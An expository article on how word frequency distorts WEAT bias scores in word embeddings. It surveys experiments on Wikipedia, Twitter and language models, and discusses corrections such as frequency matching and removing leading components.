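For neutral words, WEAT overestimates bias in a limited sense. If the true difference is zero, any distortion makes d too large in absolute value, and under the proof's assumptions, unequal norms on both sides produce such a distortion. Ethayarajh and colleagues' other support for the claim is Proposition 2, which concerns tests with one word in each target list.

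Even this limited claim depends on what counts as neutral. The 2019 definition is based only on how often w occurs near a and b themselves. But embeddings also place words close together when they share neighbours. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of "Toronto" and "Melbourne", which are close because both are cities that appear in similar contexts. A job title could occur equally often near "he" and "she" and still share most of its other neighbours with one of them. Its WEAT score would then show an association even though the word is unbiased under the 2019 definition, and frequency would not be the cause of the disagreement.

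When words do have a real association, the distortion can lower the average effect size rather than raise it. Suppose the true difference is 0.04 and the distortion is 0.024, equally likely to point either way. The measured difference is then 0.064 or 0.016, which averages to the correct 0.04. But the corresponding effect sizes, 1.46 and 0.52, average 0.99, which is below the correct 1.11 because d rises more slowly as it approaches its ceiling. A distortion larger than the true difference would increase the average size of the measured difference, so the result also depends on the strength of the real association.

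Ono and colleagues adjusted the vectors of seven models so that they spread evenly in all directions, then reran the ten standard tests on each model. Of the 70 combinations of model and test, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. The adjustment removes more than frequency effects, so this is only indirect evidence against treating an uncorrected d as an upper limit.

WEAT would systematically overestimate bias only if frequency gaps regularly matched the stereotypes under test. That could easily happen with names. If a majority group's names are more common in a corpus than a minority's, and pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, the product of the two frequency gaps has the same sign as the prejudice. If the minority's names are more common, the same mechanism would hide the prejudice or make it appear reversed. Proposition 1 isn't enough to determine which case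 applies, because that depends on the word lists and the corpus.

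## Experiments that change word frequency and little else

Under the product rule, if "he" is more common than "she" in a text, common words should score as more male than rare words, even when the text links none of them to either sex. Two studies with Francisco Valentini as first author test this on the English Wikipedia of April 2021. The first measures gender scores across a whole vocabulary before and after shuffling the text. The second deletes sentences to make "he" rarer, then retrains the vectors.

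### Gender scores across a vocabulary

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, the target words are nearly all of the 222,000 words that occur at least 100 times in Wikipedia. Each word's association score s is its mean cosine similarity with eight female terms minus its mean cosine similarity with eight male terms, so a positive score means the word is closer on average to the female terms.

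| Female terms (A) | Occurrences | Male terms (B) | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| her | 3,720,408 | he | 11,815,189 |
| she | 3,517,570 | his | 9,603,118 |
| daughter | 294,043 | him | 1,811,552 |
| female | 282,159 | son | 541,828 |
| woman | 236,954 | man | 443,881 |
| sister | 179,511 | brother | 287,544 |
| girl | 141,616 | male | 181,471 |
| hers | 5,706 | boy | 124,326 |

"He" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. The score gives every attribute word equal weight, so the frequency of a typical word matters more than the totals. On a logarithmic scale, the average frequency is about 280,000 for the female terms and about 870,000 for the male terms. "Hers" alone accounts for half of that gap, but "female" and "girl" are more common than "male" and "boy".

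The researchers sorted the target words into groups by frequency and divided each group's mean score by the standard deviation within the group. They call the result Cohen's d and use the usual labels of small, medium and large. It measures how far one group's average lies from zero, so it differs from WEAT's d, which compares two lists.

In pretrained GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,200 most frequent words leaned male with large effects, and less frequent words leaned female with medium to large effects. In word2vec vectors from Google News, the 100 most frequent words shifted strongly towards male, and less frequent words leaned slightly female. Vectors that the researchers trained on Wikipedia gave similar results. In these vectors, GloVe scores became more male as word frequency rose, and frequent words in SGNS leaned male with medium to large effects.

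Common words might really keep more male company in Wikipedia. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the corpus five times, trained vectors on each version and averaged each word's five scores. Frequent words still looked male with both methods. The effects were large from about 10,000 occurrences upwards, a range that includes some 11,800 words, or 5 per cent of the vocabulary. Rare words still looked female in GloVe, while in SGNS they looked slightly male. (A measure computed directly from co-occurrence counts showed no clear dependence on frequency.)

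Averaging over five shuffles probably makes these effects look larger than they would in a single embedding. It cancels some of the random noise in each word's score, which shrinks the standard deviation but not the mean. If all the variation within a group were independent noise, the effect would be √5, or about 2.2, times as large as in a single run. The effects may therefore not qualify as "large" in a single embedding, but the averaging gives no reason to doubt their direction.

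The shuffled result changes how one can read an earlier finding. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) scored words in GloVe vectors trained on web text and found that 77 per cent of the 1,000 most frequent words were closer to male terms than to female ones. The share was 65 per cent for the top 10,000 and 55 per cent for the top 100,000. Because these groups overlap, the share was lower for the added words alone, at 64 per cent for those ranked 1,001 to 10,000 and 54 per cent for those ranked 10,001 to 100,000. Caliskan and colleagues call their finding direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English.

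But a similar slope appears in text with no content, so the percentages aren't evidence that common words have masculine associations. They may reflect only the greater frequency of words like "he". *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* acknowledges that this imbalance is arguably a masculine default of its own, but one can measure it by counting pronouns.

### Making "he" rarer

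Shuffling removes the associations but keeps the frequencies the same. In the second study, Valentini and colleagues did roughly the reverse. They used "she" as the only word in A and "he" as the only word in B, and deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word reached a target frequency. The 2019 proof lacked an experiment like this one, which varies the frequency of an attribute word.

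| Corpus | Occurrences of "she" | Occurrences of "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10^6.55 (3.5 million) | 10^7.07 (11.8 million) |
| First reduced corpus | 10^6.53 (3.4 million) | 10^6 (1 million) |
| Second reduced corpus | 10^6.52 (3.3 million) | 10^5 (100,000) |
| Third reduced corpus | 10^6.52 (3.3 million) | 10^4 (10,000) |

Random deletion changes how often "he" occurs but barely changes the mix of words around it. If "doctor" makes up one in 10,000 of the words near "he" before the deletion, it should still make up about one in 10,000 afterward, because the surviving sentences are a random sample of the old ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a word as neutral or biased by comparing p(w | he) with p(w | she), so a neutral word should stay neutral.

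The match is only approximate, partly because of chance. At 10,000 occurrences, "he" has at most about 200,000 neighbouring words left. "Doctor" would be among them about 20 times, give or take four or five, and many rare words would not appear at all. Sentences that contain both pronouns also disappear, so "she" loses about 7 per cent of its occurrences.

A more serious complication is that the deletions also change the contexts of other words. If "war" often occurs in sentences with "he", the remaining text mentions men less often near "war". Some movement towards "she" could therefore accurately reflect the edited corpus. The change in contexts can't easily explain why a word would move towards "he" as "he" becomes rarer, so words that do this are stronger evidence of a frequency effect.

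Valentini and colleagues scored words from the Glasgow Norms, a set of about 5,500 English words that people have rated for how masculine or feminine they seem. They left out homonyms, capitalised words, words missing from any of the vocabularies, and words that moved to a different frequency group when the corpus shrank. That left 4,384 target words. As "he" became rarer, the average scores changed as follows:

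| Method | Frequent target words | Less frequent target words |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS | more female | about the same |
| FastText | more female | more female |
| GloVe | more female | more male |

With FastText, the average score leaned female in every frequency group once "he" was rare enough. A researcher who tested only one word in that corpus could report a strong female bias without noticing that almost any other word would have given the same result.

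GloVe showed the largest distortion. Words with at least 100,000 occurrences moved towards "she", and words with fewer than 10,000 moved towards "he". Each group therefore moved towards the pronoun closer to it in frequency.

### Battle, hostess and lioness

To show how this affects individual words, Valentini and colleagues drew one word rated male, one rated female and one rated neutral from each of five frequency groups, and tracked their GloVe scores as "he" became rarer. "War" and "battle", which people rate as masculine, ended up scoring as more female than "hostess", as did the neutral words "new" and "art". "Lioness" moved the other way and ended up scoring as more male than "wrestler", "battle" or "war".

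These examples come from the method with the largest distortion, and from corpora in which "he" is up to 330 times rarer than "she". An ordinary English corpus is unlikely to have such an imbalance. The examples show that frequency alone can reverse a ranking, but not that it commonly does. However, less familiar attribute words, such as the names of small groups, can easily differ in frequency by a factor of ten or a hundred.

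Changing word frequency also had the same effect on words that are gendered by definition, such as "daughter" and "grandpa", as on words that are gendered only by stereotype, such as "beauty" and "battle", so a clear difference in meaning doesn't prevent the distortion.

Valentini and colleagues repeated the experiment with "african" and "european", and with "rich" and "poor". The original corpus contains about 380,000 occurrences of "european" and 160,000 of "poor". They reduced each to 100,000 and then 10,000, and in another version raised each to a million by copying randomly chosen sentences that contained the word. Copying sentences adds no new contexts, so like removing them, it leaves the mixture of neighbouring words roughly intact. Copying sentences containing "poor" also made "rich" about a quarter more frequent, so the word meant to stay constant didn't always do so.

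Each method gave much the same pattern as it had with "she" and "he", so the gender results are unlikely to come from a peculiarity of pronouns or of the sentences that contain them.

Valentini and colleagues also kept "he" at its original frequency and deleted sentences with "she". In GloVe and SGNS, frequent target words again shifted towards the more frequent pronoun, now "he". FastText behaved differently from before, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

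### Which account fits the shifts

In the norm account, the score of a neutral target word is c / ‖w‖ times (1/‖she‖ − 1/‖he‖). Making "he" rarer changes the length of its vector and so changes the second factor, which is the same for every target word. The scores of all neutral words must therefore move in the same direction, though possibly by different amounts, unless c is positive for some words and negative for others. The FastText results in the main experiment fit this prediction and the SGNS results fit it loosely, but in GloVe the scores of frequent and rare words moved in opposite directions.

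If c is positive, words can become more female only if the vector for "he" gets longer as "he" gets rarer. That also conflicts with Wilson and Schakel's experiment, which varied frequency while holding contexts nearly constant and produced shorter vectors for rarer words. A negative c would remove the conflict, but Valentini and colleagues don't report the lengths or inner products that would settle the matter.

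The shared-direction account explains the results better. If f(w) is the position of word w along a direction that follows frequency, that direction contributes f(w) × (f(she) − f(he)) to the word's score. If the deletions lower f(he) by 0.1, each score changes by 0.1 × f(w), so it rises for words with a positive f and falls for words with a negative f. The values of f below are invented to match the observed directions of change.

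| Method | f, frequent words | f, rare words | Shift, frequent words | Shift, rare words | Difference between shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| SGNS | 0.4 | 0 | +0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| FastText | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.06 | +0.02 | 0.04 |

The only difference between the three patterns could therefore be where zero lies along the frequency direction. For SGNS, a value near zero for rare words also fits the result from the shuffled Wikipedia, where rare words had low cosines with one another. The same account explains the vocabulary study, where the male terms are more frequent. Frequent words should then look male in both methods and rare words should look female in GloVe, as they did.

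The position of zero affects single-word scores but cancels out of WEAT. In all three rows, a list of frequent words moves towards "she" by 0.04 relative to a list of rare words. The FastText row is the least reliable, because its result with "she" is odd and because its words might all have moved by a similar amount, which would cancel out of d.

GloVe draws rare words together, possibly because it fits only pairs that occur at least once. In the original corpus, a word with 1,000 occurrences would have "he" as a neighbour up to about 200 times by chance. With "he" at 10,000 occurrences, the expected number is about 0.2. GloVe leaves the pair out if it never occurs, and any pair that does occur has at least five times the expected number of occurrences. The pairs that GloVe fits therefore make rare words look more closely associated than they are. Neither study tests this explanation.

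### From single scores to d

Both studies measure s for individual words, but neither reports d for two lists of target words. An effect on s doesn't necessarily carry over to d, because d also depends on the spread of the scores. The job titles that Schröder and colleagues tested illustrate this.

No published experiment appears to have varied the frequency of target words and reported the resulting d. The closest is a preliminary test in *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which added extra copies of sentences containing "boy" to a corpus and retrained GloVe. The length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for "man" and "woman", whose frequencies hadn't been deliberately altered. The direction of the difference between "boy" and "girl" also changed more than the others did. The paper reports WEAT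 effect sizes only to compare methods of removing bias.

Other studies compare words that already differ in frequency. Vallebueno and colleagues, for example, found that a measure of anti-Asian bias was higher for more frequent surnames. But the most frequent surnames included those of historical figures such as Mao, so the lists differed in meaning as well as frequency.

The vocabulary study allows a rough estimate of d. In the pretrained GloVe vectors, frequent words leaned male with a large effect, and less frequent words leaned female with a medium to large effect. Suppose the average was −0.8 standard deviations for frequent words and 0.5 for rare words, the conventional thresholds for large and medium effects, and both groups had the same spread. A test with rare words as X, frequent words as Y and gender terms as attributes would then have a Cohen's D of 1.3 and a d of about 1.1. This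 d is as large as the published effect for mathematics and arts, although some of it could come from real associations.

Shuffled text contains no real associations. For SGNS, the thresholds for a large male effect in frequent words and a small one in rare words, −0.8 and −0.2, imply a d of about 0.6. If averaging over the five shuffles inflated those effects as much as possible, d would be nearer 0.3 in a single embedding. Random labels typically produce a d of 0.5 with eight words per list, so a distortion of this size would be hard to notice in a short test. With 32 words per list, random labels typically produce a d of 0.25, so the distortion would be easier to detect but also easier to mistake for bias.

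These estimates assume that one target list contains only frequent words and the other only rare ones. The distortion would be smaller for lists that overlap in frequency.

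## Personal names as target words: rare names and racial bias scores

Few pairs of word lists split neatly into common and rare words. Lists of personal names come closest, because some names belong to far more people than others, and writers mention some of those people far more often. Wolfe and Caliskan counted 3,757 American first names in the training texts of four language models, or in reconstructions of those texts. They labelled each name by the most common race and sex of the people who have it. The table gives the median number of occurrences per name in Wikipedia and in C4, a large collection of web text.

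| Names | Wikipedia | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 163,014 |
| Black men | 21,857 | 125,743 |
| White women | 5,968 | 41,710 |
| Black women | 1,566 | 16,843 |

The typical white man's name is about 1.3 times as frequent as the typical Black man's name. For women, the ratio is 3.8 in Wikipedia and 2.5 in C4. Men's and women's names differ even more in frequency, so the career and family test, which uses male and female names as targets, may also compare lists of unequal frequency.

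### The names that the first tests dropped

The original race tests matched the number of names in each list but not their frequency. The names for the first test came from the 1998 reaction-time study, which had 50 per group. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues deleted the African American names that were too rare in the web text, then deleted the same number of European American names at random, which left 32 in each list. They did the same with the names from the hiring study, reducing each group from 18 to 16.

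Deleting the rarest names from one list raises that list's average frequency, while random deletion leaves the other list's average roughly unchanged, so the gap narrows but may not close. Suppose five European American names occur 100,000, 30,000, 10,000, 3,000 and 1,000 times, and five African American names occur 10,000, 3,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 times. The geometric mean frequency of the first list is about 20 times that of the second. After deleting the two rarest African American names and two random European American names, it would still be about three times as high on average.

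*Unequal Representations* (2020) followed the same practice, randomly removing names until each combination of race and sex had 13. It also excluded Diamond, Precious, Kenya and Ebony, four Black women's names that have other meanings. The hiring study's list includes Kenya and Ebony. Most occurrences of "Kenya" in a large corpus presumably refer to the country, so two lists can look better matched in frequency than they would if only uses as names were counted.

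### Tweets from 214 metropolitan areas

The main evidence that name frequency affects racial bias scores comes from a 2022 study by van Loon and colleagues. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 2010 to 2014 and assigned each to one of 214 US metropolitan areas by its coordinates or the user's stated location. They excluded retweets to keep only language that residents had written themselves.

Many areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding from scratch, so the researchers trained in two stages. They first drew an equal number of tweets from every area, about a million in total, and trained a baseline word2vec model with 100-dimensional vectors. They then further trained a separate copy of this model for each area on 500,000 local tweets. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. Each round used about 107 million local tweets, or a tenth of the collection.

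The test words were the combined lists from the 2017 race tests, minus any that were too rare for the baseline model. A high score meant that white names were closer to pleasant words, and Black names to unpleasant ones. The researchers compared each area's score with five outcomes:

- implicit bias, the average result of online Implicit Association Tests on race
- explicit bias, how much more warmly the same people said they felt towards white than Black Americans
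- racial resentment among white respondents to a national survey
- opposition to affirmative action among white respondents to that survey
- residential segregation between Black and white residents in 2010

The next table gives the coefficients in standard deviations. A value of 0.23 means that areas one standard deviation higher on the WEAT score were, on average, 0.23 standard deviations higher on the outcome. An asterisk marks significance at the 5 per cent level.

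| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

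The standard controls are poverty, education, population size and density, the rural share and region. The last row controls only for the Black names' share of all occurrences of the test's names in an area's tweets, and no coefficient in it is significant. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that all five relationships are spurious and that WEAT was acting as "a noisy proxy measuring how rare Black names are".

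The study's explanation is the product rule, applied to two frequency gaps, one between the groups of names and one between the pleasant words and the rarer unpleasant ones. Where few Black people live, tweets rarely mention Black names, so those names end up closer to the unpleasant words. The study measures the gap between names in each area, but cites earlier research on language in general for the gap between pleasant and unpleasant words.

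Three of the five outcomes ran opposite to the expected direction. Anti-Black scores were lower in areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment, in areas with more opposition to affirmative action, and in more segregated areas. A valid measure of local prejudice is unlikely to be higher where white residents report less resentment.

The makeup of the samples may explain the mixed signs. The averages for implicit and explicit bias include everyone who took the online test, whereas the two survey measures cover only white respondents. If Black test-takers favour white people less on average, areas with more Black residents will have lower measured bias. The WEAT score would also be lower there because Black names are more common, so the two would correlate positively even if white residents' attitudes were the same everywhere. White resentment and segregation could still be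 higher in these areas, which would make their correlations with the WEAT score negative. Van Loon and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### What the regressions establish

The coefficient for explicit bias loses significance once name frequency is added, but it isn't necessarily zero. With 214 areas and no controls, the margin of error is about ±0.13. If that margin stayed about the same with the control, the coefficient of 0.10 would be compatible with anything from −0.03 to 0.23, including the original value.

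Segregation is the clearest exception to the claim that name frequency explains everything. Its coefficient is −0.12 with the standard controls, with the Black share of the population and with name frequency, but it is significant only with the standard controls because the margin of error is larger in the other two cases. Name frequency reduced the segregation coefficient by about a third, and the coefficients for implicit bias and racial resentment by about three quarters.

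Name frequency is also hard to separate from the racial makeup of the population. In the study's preprint, van Loon and colleagues report that the Black share of the population explains over half the variance in the share of Black names. If white people who live in areas with few Black residents do write about Black people more negatively, controlling for name frequency would remove some of this real bias along with any artefact. The regression results don't show whether this happens.

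The last two rows of the table are only weak evidence that the names matter more than the population. For implicit bias, the coefficient is 0.12 after controlling for the population share and 0.06 after controlling for name frequency. The other differences between the two rows are 0.06 or less, and for segregation there is none. All of these differences are well within the margin of error for a single coefficient.

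The study also uses S, the sum of scores without the division by a standard deviation, so it doesn't show how d would behave. An area's S can be high because its cosines are more spread out overall, which d would partly correct. A sum is also distorted when the word lists differ in length. In the 2016 draft, the two sets of race lists combined have 27 pleasant words and 32 unpleasant ones. The formula in the Twitter study adds up scores for these words, each measuring how much closer a word is to white names than to Black ones. If every word were closer to white names by 0.05, the sums for pleasant and unpleasant words would differ by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, even though both kinds of words lean equally. Van Loon and colleagues don't report how long the lists were after they removed rare words.

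The two-stage training may have created a frequency effect of its own. A name that rarely occurs in an area's 500,000 tweets keeps nearly the same vector as in the baseline model, while the vectors of common words change. This difference could explain part of the link with name frequency, which would then be weaker in an embedding trained from scratch.

The regressions are more convincing alongside the Wikipedia experiments. When Valentini and colleagues changed how often "european" occurred while leaving its contexts roughly intact, scores that compared it with "african" shifted. This shows that frequency can change an ethnicity score, and the Twitter study makes it likely that this happened in a real application. Together, these results are good reason to distrust comparisons of WEAT scores between regions where the names differ in frequency. They don't show that the local scores contain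 no real bias, or that frequency accounts for the published d of 1.41 for the names from the reaction-time study.

### Rare names in language models

Wolfe and Caliskan looked for a similar relationship within minority groups. They placed each name in the sentence "This person's name is" followed by the name, took its vector from the model, and scored it with the single-category version of WEAT. Among Asian, Black and Hispanic names in BERT, the rank correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.492, so the rarer names scored as more unpleasant. That is the figure in the paper's abstract, but the full results are much less uniform:

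| Model | 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words | 8 pleasant and 8 unpleasant words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.492 | −0.021 |
| GPT-2 | −0.011 | −0.022 |
| T5 | 0.020 | 0.229 |
| XLNet | −0.139 | 0.020 |

Only one of the eight correlations is large, and in BERT it disappears with the shorter attribute lists, even though six of the eight pleasant words in the shorter list are also in the longer one. The choice of attribute words therefore matters as much as the rarity of the names. Pooling the groups also makes a correlation with frequency harder to interpret. Black men's names are the most frequent in the pool and Hispanic women's names are among the rarest, so the correlation could partly reflect differences between these groups.

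Rarity doesn't always make a name's score more prejudiced. In BERT, common female names were more strongly associated with family than rare ones were, with a correlation of −0.553 between frequency and association with careers. The correlation was −0.333 in XLNet and close to zero in GPT-2 and T5. Wolfe and Caliskan suggest that more frequent exposure to a female name in training reinforces the stereotype.

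They attributed the behaviour of rare names to overfitting, meaning that a model ties a name too closely to the few contexts in which it appeared in its training data. Part of their evidence was that the representations of rare names seemed to change more between a model's input and its later layers. Wolfe withdrew that finding in the 2022 erratum, so the overfitting explanation now has less support, but the correlations with bias are unaffected.

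van Loon and colleagues point out that a correlation within minority names doesn't show that frequency explains the difference between minority and majority names, which is what WEAT measures. Their own study compares the groups directly, but only with word2vec.

### A skew towards European names

In *Whose Centre Holds?* (*Social Science Computer Review*, 2026), Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus tried to estimate how much of the racial skew in three static embeddings is due to word frequency. They averaged the vectors of African names, subtracted the average for European names, and measured where 180 supposedly neutral words, such as those for tools and places, lay along the resulting line. This measure is closely related to the association score s, with the names as attribute words.

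In all three embeddings, the neutral words lay closer to the European names on average. The skew was much larger in vectors trained on Wikipedia, web pages and news (−0.31) than in those trained on South African news or Google News (−0.04 in each). In the first embedding, at least 99 per cent of the neutral words were on the European side. Ohamadike and colleagues interpret this as whiteness serving as the unmarked norm, the category that writers leave unstated. (The five people who rated the words for neutrality barely agreed with one another, so the word list is less secure than the rest of the design.)

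They conclude that frequency plays a meaningful role but explains only a small part of the skew, partly because the neutral words' frequency explained less than 17 per cent of the variation in their positions. But that figure concerns why some neutral words lie further towards the European names than others. If the names' frequency shifted every neutral word towards the European names by the same amount, the neutral words' frequency would explain none of the variation, even though the names' frequency caused the entire skew.

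In their other, more informative check, they replaced the common neutral words with 189 rare ones. The skew towards European names persisted in the Wikipedia-based embedding and nearly disappeared in the South African one. In Google News, it became a modest skew towards African names for most of the name lists. Frequency may therefore account for most of the small skew in the South African and Google News embeddings, but much less of the large skew in the Wikipedia-based one. The rare words also differ from the common ones in meaning, so these results only suggest how much frequency contributes.

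WEAT counts only differences between pleasant and unpleasant words, so a skew that all words share would cancel out. The study also placed 192 positive and 192 negative words along the line, and overall the positive words lay further towards the European names, which is the pattern a WEAT race test would detect. However, the frequency checks on the skew used only neutral words, so they don't show whether positive words lean that way because of their meaning or because they are more common. The result also may not carry over to American names, because *Anchoring race*, the source of the name lists, found that American names gave less generalisable measures of race than sub-Saharan African and European names.

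### Is being mentioned less part of the bias?

Wolfe and Caliskan object to treating frequency only as a source of error. In their view, how often a society represents a group is part of what race and gender mean in that society, so a model that handles rare minority names differently reproduces a real disadvantage. Similarly, Caliskan and colleagues included frequency alongside syntax and meaning in their 2022 analysis of gender bias. Ohamadike and colleagues add that repeated mention is one way a group comes to seem normal.

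*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* agrees that mentioning some people more often than others is a bias, but argues that this can be measured by counting words. Association bias concerns the contexts in which a text portrays people, and a measure of it should not depend on how often they appear.

The reply is persuasive for research on texts, because WEAT measures unequal mention poorly. Suppose 5 per cent of residents in one city are Black and Black names make up 2 per cent of name mentions, while in another city the figures are 30 and 12 per cent. Relative to population, both cities mention Black names equally often. On the frequency account, WEAT would still score the first city as more anti-Black. And if a researcher chose rare pleasant words and common unpleasant ones, the same shortage of Black names would push the score the other way. Counting name mentions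 avoids both problems and lets the researcher decide whether to adjust for population.

*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined how 12 tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens for language models, handle first names. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 47.2 per cent of white-associated names were kept whole by at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6 per cent of Black-associated names. After adjusting for sex, name length and the number of Florida voters with each name, the odds of being kept whole were still 0.42 times as high for Black-associated names as for white-associated ones. Tokenizers generally reserve whole tokens for strings that are common in text, so a likely reason is that people write Black-associated names less often than the number of bearers would suggest.

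The answer is different for an audit of a working system. Valentini and colleagues limit their criticism to estimates of bias in a corpus, and say that measuring bias in language systems is a separate matter. If a recruitment program ranks applicants lower because their names are rare, the artefact harms them even if the training text never disparaged them.

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six language models choose between pairs of first names to fill a gap in a sentence, and collected 300,000 responses. The models chose popular names more often than less popular ones and white names more often than others, and popularity had a larger effect than race. An auditor who compares popular white names with rare Black ones would attribute both effects to race. A correction aimed only at race would do nothing for a white applicant with a rare name.

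## Corrections that keep the cosine: balanced frequencies and adjusted vectors

An auditor can separate the effect of race from that of popularity by comparing white and Black names that are equally popular. Auditors can match word frequencies in the same way for any WEAT, and by the product rule it is enough to match either the two target lists or the two attribute lists.

### Matching the word lists

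Valentini and colleagues suggest building A and B from words with similar average frequencies where possible. Matching the frequencies of X and Y would also work, but matching A and B is usually better because it removes the distortion from each target word's score, so the same A and B can be used with any targets. Matching only X and Y leaves errors in the scores that can still lower d.

Removing the six pronouns from the gender terms in the study of Wikipedia's whole vocabulary brings the male and female lists much closer in frequency. On a logarithmic scale, the eight male terms are about 3.1 times as frequent as the eight female ones. The five words left in each list, from "daughter" and "son" to "girl" and "boy", average about 219,000 occurrences for the female terms and 275,000 for the male ones, a ratio of 1.3. However, the shorter lists leave out the words that writers use most often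 to refer to men and women, so they no longer measure quite the same thing.

Equal average log frequencies may not be enough, because a word's position along the frequency direction needn't rise linearly with its log frequency. Suppose the position is 0 for a word with 100 occurrences, 0.3 for one with 10,000 and 0.4 for one with a million. If A has two words with 10,000 occurrences each, and B has one with 100 and one with a million, both lists average 10,000 on the logarithmic scale, but A's average position is 0.3 and B's is 0.2. Pairing each word in A with an equally frequent word in B avoids this problem, however position varies with frequency.

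Names are the hardest words to match by frequency. The typical white man's name is about 18 times as frequent in Wikipedia as the typical Black woman's name, so matched lists would need unusually rare white men's names and unusually common Black women's names. A Black woman's name might be common because of one celebrity, because many white women share it, or because it has another meaning, as "Kenya" does. Lists matched by frequency could then differ in what the names refer to.

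Keeping the names and matching the pleasant and unpleasant words by frequency is easier, since English has plenty of both. But the original lists came from experiments on people, so a test with new lists no longer repeats those experiments, and its results are harder to compare with theirs.

Matching also requires word counts, which downloadable vectors usually don't include. The files generally list words from most to least frequent, so a word's rank can serve as a rough substitute. Counts from another corpus are riskier, because a name that is common in Wikipedia may be rare in news.

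The effect size d doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so it can stay large even after partial frequency matching has reduced the distortion. The difference in mean scores better shows whether the matching worked.

### Editing the text before training

Some words, such as "he" and "she", have no substitute, but researchers can change how often they occur in the training text. Valentini and colleagues suggest copying randomly chosen documents until A and B are balanced in frequency. In their own experiments, they deleted or copied single sentences to set a word's frequency.

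A researcher would have to delete about 8.3 million of the 11.8 million occurrences of "he" in the Wikipedia corpus to make it as rare as "she". Deleting the sentences that contain them could remove as much as a tenth of the corpus's 78 million sentences. Alternatively, the researcher could raise the frequency of "she" by copying the sentences that contain it until each appears 3.4 times on average.

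Either method also changes the frequencies of other words. Extra copies of sentences with "she" would add occurrences of "her", which helps because "her" is rarer than "his", but also of "girl", which is already more common than "boy". Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that balancing every word in a longer list at once can be difficult. The product rule makes this a little easier, since only the lists' average positions have to match.

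Copying sentences adds no new information about how a rare word is used. If a name occurs 100 times and a researcher makes 100 copies of each sentence, the name has 10,000 occurrences but still only 100 different contexts. The program then fits chance patterns in those contexts as strongly as it fits the real patterns in a common word's use. Deleting occurrences of the common word instead discards informative contexts.

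Retraining is quick for a corpus of this size. On a desktop computer, Valentini and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes per pass for GloVe and 0.5 to 1.2 hours for SGNS and FastText. But the web corpus behind the 2017 GloVe results is 700 times as large, and most people who use those vectors don't have the text. Valentini and colleagues propose both matching and copying in their conclusion, but they don't test how well either corrects a bias score.

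### Frequency as a control variable

A study that compares many corpora can adjust for frequency in the analysis without changing the word lists or the texts. Van Loon and colleagues did this for their 214 metropolitan areas by adding the Black names' share of all name mentions to each regression. The WEAT coefficient then describes how an outcome such as implicit bias varies with the WEAT score among areas with similar shares. None of the five WEAT coefficients remained significant after this adjustment.

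They recommend that other researchers who use WEAT this way consider a similar control. The product rule suggests a more exact control for each corpus, which is the gap in log frequency between the two groups of names multiplied by the corresponding gap between pleasant and unpleasant words. The Black names' share reflects only the names, so it would not account for distortion that arises because people in one area use unpleasant words more often.

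A share is also on a different scale from log frequency. A linear regression treats a rise in the Black names' share from 1 to 2 per cent the same as a rise from 20 to 21 per cent, but the first raises the log ratio of Black to white names about 11 times as much.

The greater danger, as with the Twitter study, is that the control removes any real bias that varies with the Black share of the population. The control also makes the estimate less precise. If name frequency explained 75 per cent of the variation in WEAT scores, controlling for it would roughly double the standard error of the WEAT coefficient, and a real relationship could lose statistical significance without getting any weaker.

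A single corpus gives only one frequency gap, so a regression isn't possible. A researcher could instead subtract from each target word's score the average score of equally frequent words in the same embedding. This would remove the tendency of common words to look male, but it would also remove any real tendency of common words to occur near male words. Scores from a shuffled copy of the text would be a safer baseline, because shuffling leaves no real associations to subtract. But this baseline requires the original text and assumes that the artefact is equally large in ordered and shuffled text.

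### Removing the leading components

The remaining remedies change the vectors. Mu and Viswanath subtract the average vector from every word vector, find the directions of greatest variation, and delete each vector's component along the top few. If one of those directions follows frequency, every word ends up at zero along it, so both gaps in the product rule are zero for any word lists.

As a rule of thumb, they remove one component for every 100 entries in a vector, so three for the usual 300. In their main experiments, they removed three from word2vec and two from GloVe. This reverses the common practice of keeping the strongest components and discarding the weakest as noise.

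The altered vectors usually agreed better with human ratings of how similar two words are. For GloVe, the rank correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.52 on a set of rare words, but it fell from 0.77 to 0.74 on the oldest of the seven data sets.

*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) gives the usual justification for deleting a direction that follows word frequency, which is that frequency is arguably unrelated to meaning. This is doubtful for tests of pleasantness, because people use positive words more often than negative ones. The direction may therefore also contain part of the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words, and deleting it could remove some of the association that the test is supposed to measure.

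The leading component also depends on which words are included in the analysis. According to *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026), it mainly contrasts function words such as "the" and "of" with rarer content words. Leaving out the 100 most frequent words weakened this contrast and made topic differences more visible in the leading components. A researcher who leaves out function words and then deletes the top component may therefore remove topic differences and keep much of the frequency effect.

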